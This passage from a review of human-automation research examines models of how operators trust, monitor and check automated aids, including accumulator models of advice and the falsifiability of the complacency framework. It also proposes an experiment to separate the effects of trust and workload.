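Each term can have its own weight. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes a similar assumption in engineering models of monitoring, in which the chance that people process information depends on its relative expected value and the cost of getting it.

Suppose an operator has a tracking display in front of her and some gauges to one side. The expectancy of the gauges is the number of malfunctions she expects the automation to miss in ten minutes. The share of time she spends looking at each display is its attraction divided by the total. All weights are 1, and the other scores are invented:

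| Situation | Attraction of tracking | Attraction of gauges | Share of time on gauges |
|---|---|---|---|
| The automation misses seven malfunctions | 2 − 0 + (13 × 2) = 28 | 1 − 1 + (7 × 2) = 14 | 33% |
| The automation misses two | 2 − 0 + (13 × 2) = 28 | 1 − 1 + (2 × 2) = 4 | 13% |
| The automation misses seven, and tracking matters more | 2 − 0 + (13 × 3) = 41 | 1 − 1 + (7 × 2) = 14 | 25% |

More reliable automation reduces looking from 33% to 13% because the operator expects fewer failures, and explaining this drop doesn't require a separate attitude of trust. The last row resembles the results of a 2022 experiment by Sato's group, in which task priority affected people's gaze but hardly changed their average trust.

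The 1993 results are harder for this account to explain, because people detected about the same share of failures whether automation with constant reliability missed two malfunctions or seven. Perhaps they hadn't learned the difference. But if the model infers people's expectations from where they look, that explanation will always fit the results, so to test it experimenters would need to ask people how many failures they expect.

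Asking the same question could show whether trust adds anything to the model. Among people who expect the same number of failures and do the same tasks, SEEV does not predict that the more trusting ones will look less. If they do look less, expectancy alone cannot explain the difference. Otherwise, trust may affect looking only as far as it reflects expected reliability, and the model can omit trust.

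SEEV also models only where people look, so it does not cover cases where they look at information but fail to process it. Explaining those cases requires a model of how people process what they look at.

### How advice enters a decision

Evidence-accumulation models treat a quick decision as a race between accumulators, one for each possible answer. Each accumulator collects evidence for its answer, and the first to reach its threshold determines both the answer and the time taken. Boag, Strickland and colleagues (2022) note in *Evidence accumulation modelling in the wild* that researchers historically used such models only for simple tasks but have recently extended them to more realistic ones.

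In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues used the linear ballistic accumulator to study advice to air traffic controllers. Brown and Heathcote (2008) had developed this model in *The simplest complete model of choice response time* by simplifying earlier ones. In the model, evidence for each answer grows at a constant rate during a decision. The starting points and rates vary between decisions, so the model sometimes selects the wrong answer.

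Advice could affect the race in at least three ways. It could add to the evidence for the recommended answer (excitation), slow the build-up of evidence for the other answer (inhibition), or lower the threshold for the recommended answer, so that the person needs less evidence to give it.

Suppose two aircraft really are in conflict. Evidence for "conflict" grows by 2 units a second, evidence for "no conflict" grows by 1, and both thresholds are 4. The correct answer then takes 2 seconds and the wrong one would take 4. The table shows how these times change if advice alters a rate by half a unit or a threshold by one unit:

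| Effect of the advice | Aid right: time to correct and wrong answers | Aid wrong: time to correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Excitation | 1.6 and 4.0 seconds | 2.0 and 2.7 seconds |
| Inhibition | 2.0 and 8.0 seconds | 2.7 and 4.0 seconds |
| Lower threshold | 1.5 and 4.0 seconds | 2.0 and 3.0 seconds |

Whether advice acts through excitation, inhibition or a lower threshold, correct advice widens the gap between the two answers and so reduces errors, while wrong advice narrows it. Only inhibition slows correct answers when the advice is wrong. Excitation and a lower threshold affect simple response times similarly, so researchers separate them by fitting the model to people's choices and the full spread of their response times.

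Twenty-four people each judged 2,400 pairs of aircraft, half with an aid that was right 90% of the time. They had eight seconds for each pair. Compared with matched pairs judged without the aid, correct advice raised accuracy from 89% to 94%, and wrong advice lowered it from 89% to 73%. Overall accuracy with the aid was about 92%. When people answered correctly, correct advice barely changed their response times (2.08 seconds, compared with 2.03 without the aid), but wrong advice made them much longer (2.48 seconds, compared with 2.02), which is the pattern that inhibition produces.

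The fitted model supported the same conclusion. The estimate of inhibition was 9.8 to 13.2 times its statistical uncertainty, while the estimate of excitation was only 2.1 to 2.7 times its own. Thresholds differed little between the aided and unaided conditions, and the researchers found no support for a version of the model in which advice could shift the threshold for a particular answer. In simulations, inhibition accounted for most of the benefit of correct advice and most of the harm of wrong advice.

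Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues suggested that people use inhibition because it protects them from relying on the aid alone. Enough excitation could trigger an answer before a person has looked at the aircraft, but inhibition can only hold back the answer the aid advises against. They also pointed out that similar interference occurs in the Stroop task, in which a conflicting word slows people naming a colour. This comparison makes it less certain that the inhibition is a deliberate safeguard, because Stroop interference occurs even when people want to ignore the word.

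The instructions may have contributed too. The researchers warned participants that wrongly accepting advice would be penalized much more than wrongly rejecting it, and the reward formula made the penalty nine times as large. The aid was also about as accurate as the participants. With a much better aid or a smaller penalty, people might rely more on excitation. Context also had an effect in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, where automation made people process information more efficiently on difficult tasks when each series of trials used one level of reliability, but the gain was less apparent when the levels were mixed at random.

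Even a clear finding of inhibition does not show whether attention or judgement is responsible. Evidence for "conflict" might grow slowly because of a failure of attention, where a person who has read "non-conflict" looks less carefully at the aircraft's paths, or because of discounting, where she sees that the paths converge but gives this too little weight. The model represents both with the same lower rate.

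Participants rated their trust after the experiment, and these ratings were not significantly related to how much the aid helped or hurt them. But with 24 participants and the strict statistical criterion used elsewhere in the analysis, only a correlation stronger than about .55 would have been significant.

### Caution towards advice from AI

In a medical task, the threshold seemed to matter more. Van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, asked people to agree or disagree with advice about whether an X-ray showed a fracture. Labels attributed the advice to AI or to humans, who were other participants in the first experiment and trained radiologists in the second. The analysis included 46 people per experiment, none recruited for medical expertise.

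People responded more slowly to advice labelled as AI, by 90 milliseconds in the first experiment and 47 in the second. Van Maanen and colleagues compared eight versions of the accumulator model, using a score that estimates how well each would predict data left out of the fit, so extra parameters improve the score only if they improve prediction. In the first experiment, the version that scored best let the threshold depend on the source of the advice but kept the accumulation rates the same. In the second, the most flexible version scored best, but its estimated rates for AI and human advice were almost identical.

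Van Maanen and colleagues concluded that people set higher thresholds for AI advice because they were more cautious about it. The evidence is reasonably good in the first experiment, where the estimated probability that the AI threshold was higher ranged from 82% to 99% across four comparisons. In the second experiment, it ranged from 31% to 83%, where 50% would mean no evidence either way. They described the second experiment as a replication, but these figures support that only weakly.

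A person with a higher threshold for both answers gathers more evidence before agreeing or disagreeing, which is closer to checking the advice than to rejecting it. In the first experiment, people agreed with AI and human advice about equally often. The finding is compatible with the air traffic experiment, which compared advice with no advice, whereas this study compared two supposed sources of similar advice. An attitude towards the source could therefore affect how much evidence people want, while the content of the advice affects how they process it.

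To test this idea, researchers would need to relate each person's attitude to their threshold. Van Maanen and colleagues gave participants a questionnaire about attitudes towards AI, but did not report whether those with less favourable attitudes set higher thresholds for its advice.

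## What the combined models rule out

Lee and See's framework and Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 model consist mostly of claims that one thing influences another. They include many influences without stating how strong each one is, so they may be compatible with almost any result. By contrast, a computational model's mistakes are easy to see because it predicts numbers.

The 2010 model allows for both trust and spare time to affect how often people check an automated aid, but it gives no size for either effect, so it doesn't rule out a rise or a fall in checking when the aid improves. Suppose a hospital replaces a dosing aid that is right 80% of the time with one that is right 95% of the time. Nurses trust the new aid more, which by itself would reduce the share of doses they check by ten percentage points. They also have fewer mistakes to sort out, and the spare time by itself would raise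 that share by zero to 20 points. The overall change could be anything from a fall of ten points to a rise of ten, and any result in that range would be consistent with the model.

### Why a good fit can be weak evidence

Roberts and Pashler (2000), in *How persuasive is a good fit?*, criticised the habit of believing a quantitative theory because it closely fits the data. They argued that a reader also needs to know how many of the possible results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule those results out, and whether any other result was likely. They were writing about theories with free parameters, which are numbers that researchers can adjust to suit the data. A diagram of arrows has no such numbers, but its supporters have similar freedom if it leaves out the direction or strength of an arrow.

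Suppose a researcher thinks a model has an even chance of being right. If it is wrong, she thinks operators are equally likely to check more, less or the same amount when they become tired. If the model gives a 90% chance that they will check less, and they do, her confidence in it should rise from 50% to 73%. If the model makes all three outcomes equally likely, the same result should leave her confidence at 50%.

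Rodgers and Rowe offered the astronomer Johannes Kepler as an example of a theorist vindicated by a good fit. In their *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, Roberts and Pashler answered that it was clear what Kepler's theory ruled out, so the data could plausibly have contradicted it.

Imprecise data also weaken tests of the models. Manzey and colleagues compared commission errors after five and after 20 correct diagnoses, but the results were compatible with either a large fall or a modest rise, so they could hardly have contradicted any model.

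Serlin and Lapsley's *Rationality in Psychological Research* re-examined a related problem that the psychologist Paul Meehl had raised in 1967 and 1978. Theories in physics often predict a particular value, so more precise measurement makes a wrong theory more likely to fail. Psychologists usually predict only that a difference exists, or its direction, and test this against the null hypothesis that there is no difference. Meehl argued that the null hypothesis is always false in psychology, because a difference of exactly zero almost never occurs. More precise studies therefore reject it more often, whether or not the theory is right.

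One prediction is that operators who trust the automation check less than others. If the real difference is half a percentage point, a study of 40 people will probably miss it and a study of a million will probably find it. Even then, a worthless theory would have a 50% chance of predicting the direction of the difference correctly. Meehl preferred risky predictions, which would probably fail if the theory were wrong. The prediction that a second task will cut glances at the gauges by 40% to 60% is risky because most possible results would contradict it.

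### Tired operators who checked more

Manzey's group tested the effect of sleep loss using AutoCAMS, the spacecraft simulation. Thirty-two engineering students worked two four-hour sessions a week apart, one in the daytime and one from 4 to 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. In each session, an aid correctly diagnosed 18 faults. Near the end of the second session, it misdiagnosed another. Because half the students had the daytime session first, half got the wrong diagnosis at night and half during the day.

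The researchers wrote that clear predictions were difficult to derive. Earlier work suggested that tired operators sample less information to save effort, but other studies suggested that tired people take fewer risks and so might check more.

The students checked more at night. They opened 97% of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92% by day, and spent 22.7 seconds before ordering a repair, compared with 19.6. Sleepiness might have slowed them down, but it would not by itself have made them open more readings. Seven of the 16 students given the wrong diagnosis by day accepted it, compared with one of the 16 given it at night. A gap at least this large would appear by chance about 4% of the time. At night the students also responded more slowly to one of their secondary tasks and reported more effort, apparently because they were taking more care.

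The 2010 model fits equally well whether the students checked more or less at night, because it includes the operator's state among the conditions that affect whether complacency potential shows in her attention but does not specify the direction of the effect. The students checked more, which a supporter can explain by saying that they compensated for being tired. If they had checked less, a supporter could have said that fatigue exposed their complacency potential, as it did for the imaginary water plant operator who took in one reading after a bad night.

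Dzindolet and colleagues' framework is easier to test on this point. In it, fatigue makes effort harder and lower effort increases reliance, so tired people should rely on the aid more. The sleep-loss result counts against that prediction, unless something else in the night session, such as worry about making mistakes, gave the students a stronger reason to try.

The network of causes drawn by Alberdi and colleagues shows the direction of effects but gives no numbers. A black arrowhead means that an increase in one factor raises the next, a white one means that it lowers the next, and both together mean that the effect could go either way. Readers can therefore see which links a result could contradict. The network as a whole is harder to refute because any one cause is enough to produce the outcome and the list of causes is deliberately incomplete.

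Manzey's group regarded the sleep-loss experiment as further support for the 2010 model, but for a different part of it. Among students who met the wrong diagnosis during the day, those who accepted it opened an average of 75.5% of the necessary readings across the 18 correctly diagnosed faults and the misdiagnosed one, compared with 94.9% for those who rejected it. On the misdiagnosed fault alone, the averages were 61.5% and 100%. The analysis could have shown no link between checking and errors, as a similar one had in the experiment with three levels of support. There, people who rejected the wrong diagnosis had not checked reliably more than people who accepted it.

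### Errors that the model leaves out

Parasuraman and Manzey's model leaves out errors by people who discount contradictory information or lack the knowledge to check the automation. These exclusions remove the cases most likely to contradict the claim that reduced attention leads to commission errors.

Suppose an experiment produces 20 commission errors, each by a different person. Eight people left necessary readings unopened, and five opened everything but took in too little. Another five knew about the contradiction but discounted it and followed the aid anyway, and two did not understand the readings. Reduced attention then accounts for 13 of the 20 errors, or 65%. If the researchers exclude the other seven errors as outside the model, it accounts for 13 of 13, and that figure would be 100% however common discounting was.

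Researchers should exclude people who lack the necessary knowledge before the experiment, as Reichenbach and colleagues did with their qualifying test. They can't screen out discounting this way because they discover it only by questioning people after an error, so they should count errors caused by discounting in the total and report what share of that total the model explains.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* treats discounting as a separate form of automation bias. The article distinguishes weak automation bias, in which people follow an aid without consulting readily available evidence against it, from strong automation bias, in which they know of that evidence and follow the aid anyway. It likens only the weak form to complacency. If the strong form proved common, the 2010 model could still be right about the errors it covers, but it would explain much less of what people mean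 by automation bias.

Supporters can also protect a model by blaming the measurements. In *A case study on the challenges of theory testing in psychology*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues gave the example of people who do worse at a game after drinking coffee. Many readers would keep the theory that coffee makes people alert and decide that the game was a poor measure of alertness. Similarly, someone who finds that trust has no effect on checking can blame the trust questionnaire. They may be right, since inconsistent questionnaires do hide real effects. But the researcher should decide whether the questionnaire is good enough before seeing the result, and keep to that decision whatever the result.

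### Complacency as a "folk model"

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) made a similar complaint before the 2010 model appeared. In *Human factors and folk models*, they used automation-induced complacency as their main example of a folk model, an explanation in everyday terms that lacks scientific standing. They argued that folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, that nothing could falsify such models, and that people easily extend them to situations they were never meant to cover.

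For example, an accident investigator might find that a crew missed a failure and conclude that the crew was complacent. If the missed failure is her only evidence, calling the crew complacent just renames the miss and doesn't explain why it happened.

Dekker had published a related criticism with David Woods in 2002, and Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to both articles in 2008. They defended situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation as useful scientific concepts. They argued that researchers could measure these concepts through behaviour, bodily signals and self-reports, with help from computational models. They also argued that the concepts were distinct from performance and could be falsified.

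The reply answers the criticism about labels fairly well for the three concepts it covers. It does not cover complacency, but the logs that Manzey's group kept of which readings people opened support a similar answer, because they show poor checking even when no error follows.

The reply only partly answers the charge about falsification. Researchers may measure trust and workload well and still combine them in a model that no measurement could contradict. For example, people can measure temperature precisely, but the claim that "temperature influences crime" would hold whether crime rose or fell on hot days. The reply predates the 2010 model, so it could not have settled the question for that model.

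The 2010 model places loss of situation awareness between reduced attention and error. If researchers infer from an error that an operator had lost track of the system, they cannot then use that loss to explain the error. They have to measure the operator's awareness beforehand, and the measure has to predict performance. Bakdash and colleagues claim that existing measures correlate poorly with performance, but *Human factors and ergonomics* (2025), a recent defence of the field, rejects this.

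According to the same defence, the 2008 reply "thoroughly debunked" the 2004 critique. That claim is too strong for complacency, partly because the charge of overgeneralisation remains unresolved. Experiments in which students watch gauges for an hour do not show that the same process caused the Royal Majesty to run aground. The critics Hollnagel and Dekker also wrote about the discipline again in *The ironies of 'human factors'* (2024).

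Dekker and Hollnagel proposed that researchers pay less attention to uncertain states of mind and more to characteristics of performance. Counting the readings an operator opens does this, but researchers cannot tell from a log alone whether the operator looked at a reading without seeing it or saw it and discounted it, and the two problems need different remedies.

### Predictions that could fail

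The combined models are easier to test when researchers state what would count against them. The table gives six predictions that a model combining trust and attention could reasonably make. A person's trust determines how much she checks in the trust-only account, while her other tasks determine this in the attention-only account.

| Prediction | Trust only | Attention only | What would count against a combined model | Result so far |
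|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing trust alone changes checking | Yes, at any workload | No | No change among busy people, despite a clear change in trust | No direct test; trust and dependence correlate weakly |
| Reliability affects checking less when people have no other tasks | No, the effect is the same | Yes | An equally large effect without other tasks | Supported by the 1993 detection scores, although the single task may have been too easy |
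| Giving another task priority reduces checking at the same level of trust | No | Yes | Checking falls only when trust rises | Supported for gaze in one experiment with 34 people |
| Checking falls during long use without failures | Yes, as trust grows | No, if workload stays the same | No fall among busy people over months of use | No reliable overall fall within a few hours |
| Discovering a failure increases checking | Yes | No lasting change | No increase after a surprising and costly failure | Supported, mainly for the function that failed |
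| Most commission errors involve reduced attention | No clear prediction | Yes | Most people who err had taken in the contradiction | Probably ten of 11 errors in one experiment |

The prediction that people will check more after an aid's mistake has caused them an hour of extra work is unsurprising, so confirming it gives little support to any model. A long decline in checking is a riskier prediction, and the evidence for it is mixed. In the sleep-loss experiment, checking did not fall overall, but it did fall among the seven students who later accepted the wrong diagnosis during the day. That analysis included the misdiagnosed fault itself, where students who skipped readings were more likely to accept the diagnosis, so grouping students by whether they accepted it may have produced part of the apparent decline.

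A model with two mechanisms has an unfair advantage if any result that fits either mechanism counts as support for it. Trust-only accounts cannot easily explain the effect of priority, and attention-only accounts cannot easily explain the effect of failures. A combined model can explain both effects, but so could an account that treated trust and workload as unrelated causes.

The 2010 model goes further than such a list because it implies that the mechanisms interact. Trust raises complacency potential, which should have a large effect on checking when other tasks compete for people's attention, but little or no effect when they have only the automation to watch. Neither set of experiments tested this interaction, because Manzey's group varied people's experience of failure but not their workload, and Sato's group varied workload but did not set out to change trust.

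### An experiment to separate the accounts

An experimenter could test the interaction by varying trust and workload independently. Participants would monitor a dozen gauges with an aid that usually caught malfunctions. Half would have no other task, and the other half would also track a target and manage fuel. Within each half, some would read favourable comments from earlier users of the aid and others would read complaints. The comments could all be genuine, and the experimenter would choose which ones each person saw.

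Everyone would hear that the aid missed one malfunction in 20, and how many points they would lose for each missed malfunction or tracking error. Before starting, they would rate their trust in the aid and estimate how many failures to expect. The comments should change the trust ratings but not the estimates. Otherwise, people who read complaints might check more simply because they expected more failures.

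The gauges and the aid's warning lights would occupy separate parts of the screen, and an eye tracker would count glances at the gauges. The main comparison would use only the period before the aid's first failure, because noticing a failure could change both trust and checking. Experimenters could later stop the simulation without warning and ask participants what a gauge had just shown, to find out whether they were looking at the gauges without taking in the readings.

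Using invented numbers of glances per minute, the accounts lead to different patterns:

| Account | Gauges only, lower trust | Gauges only, higher trust | Three tasks, lower trust | Three tasks, higher trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust only | 12 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| Attention only | 12 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Trust and workload as separate causes | 12 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| The 2010 model | 12 | 12 | 8 | 4 |

If higher trust reduced looking by the same amount at both workloads, trust and attention would both matter, but the 2010 model's arrangement of them would be wrong. If trust made no difference at either workload, even though the comments had clearly changed the ratings, there would be little reason to keep using trust to explain checking, at least for monitoring tasks of this length.

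The experimenter would have to decide in advance how to measure the effect of trust, because otherwise someone could choose whichever measure suited her theory. Suppose higher trust cut looking by a third at both workloads, from 12 glances to 8 for people with one task and from 6 to 4 for busy people. The effect of trust would be larger for people with one task if measured by number of glances, but the same for both groups if measured by percentage.

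A ceiling effect could also produce the pattern that the 2010 model predicts. If people with no other task could easily watch every gauge all the time, trust would not affect their monitoring, as may have happened in 1993. Using a dozen gauges makes this less likely, and a pilot study could check that people with one task still differed in how often they looked.

The experiment would need more people than most experiments in this field. If glance rates had a standard deviation of four a minute within each group, about 32 people per group, or 128 in all, would give an 80% chance of detecting the four-glance difference in the last row of the table. If the effect were half as large, the experiment would need about 500 people.

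### What a framework is for

Parasuraman and Manzey called their model a heuristic framework, and such a framework can be useful even if it is hard to refute. Researchers could use it as a checklist of what to record in a study, including the aid's reliability, the operator's other tasks, her state and what she looked at. A checklist should include everything that might matter, even factors whose effects nobody can yet predict. When Manzey's group studied sleep loss, they noted that few researchers had examined how an operator's state affects her use of automation. A model that includes operator state makes that gap harder to overlook.

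The framework also encouraged researchers to record what people check, which has produced evidence for the model as well as against parts of it. For example, one experiment found no decline in checking over a run of successes, contrary to what the model predicts. The experiment produced too few errors for error counts alone to reveal this problem.

These are good reasons to use the framework, but they are not evidence that its arrows are correct. Researchers can turn parts of it into a theory by adding the direction of each effect as they learn it. Manzey's group suggested that tired people may check more only when their overall workload is fairly low, partly because checking helps them stay awake. A revised model could therefore predict that sleep loss increases checking when people have little to do and reduces it when they are very busy. The first half of this prediction came from the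 sleep-loss experiment, so that experiment cannot also test it. A new experiment with tired people at both workloads could contradict either half.
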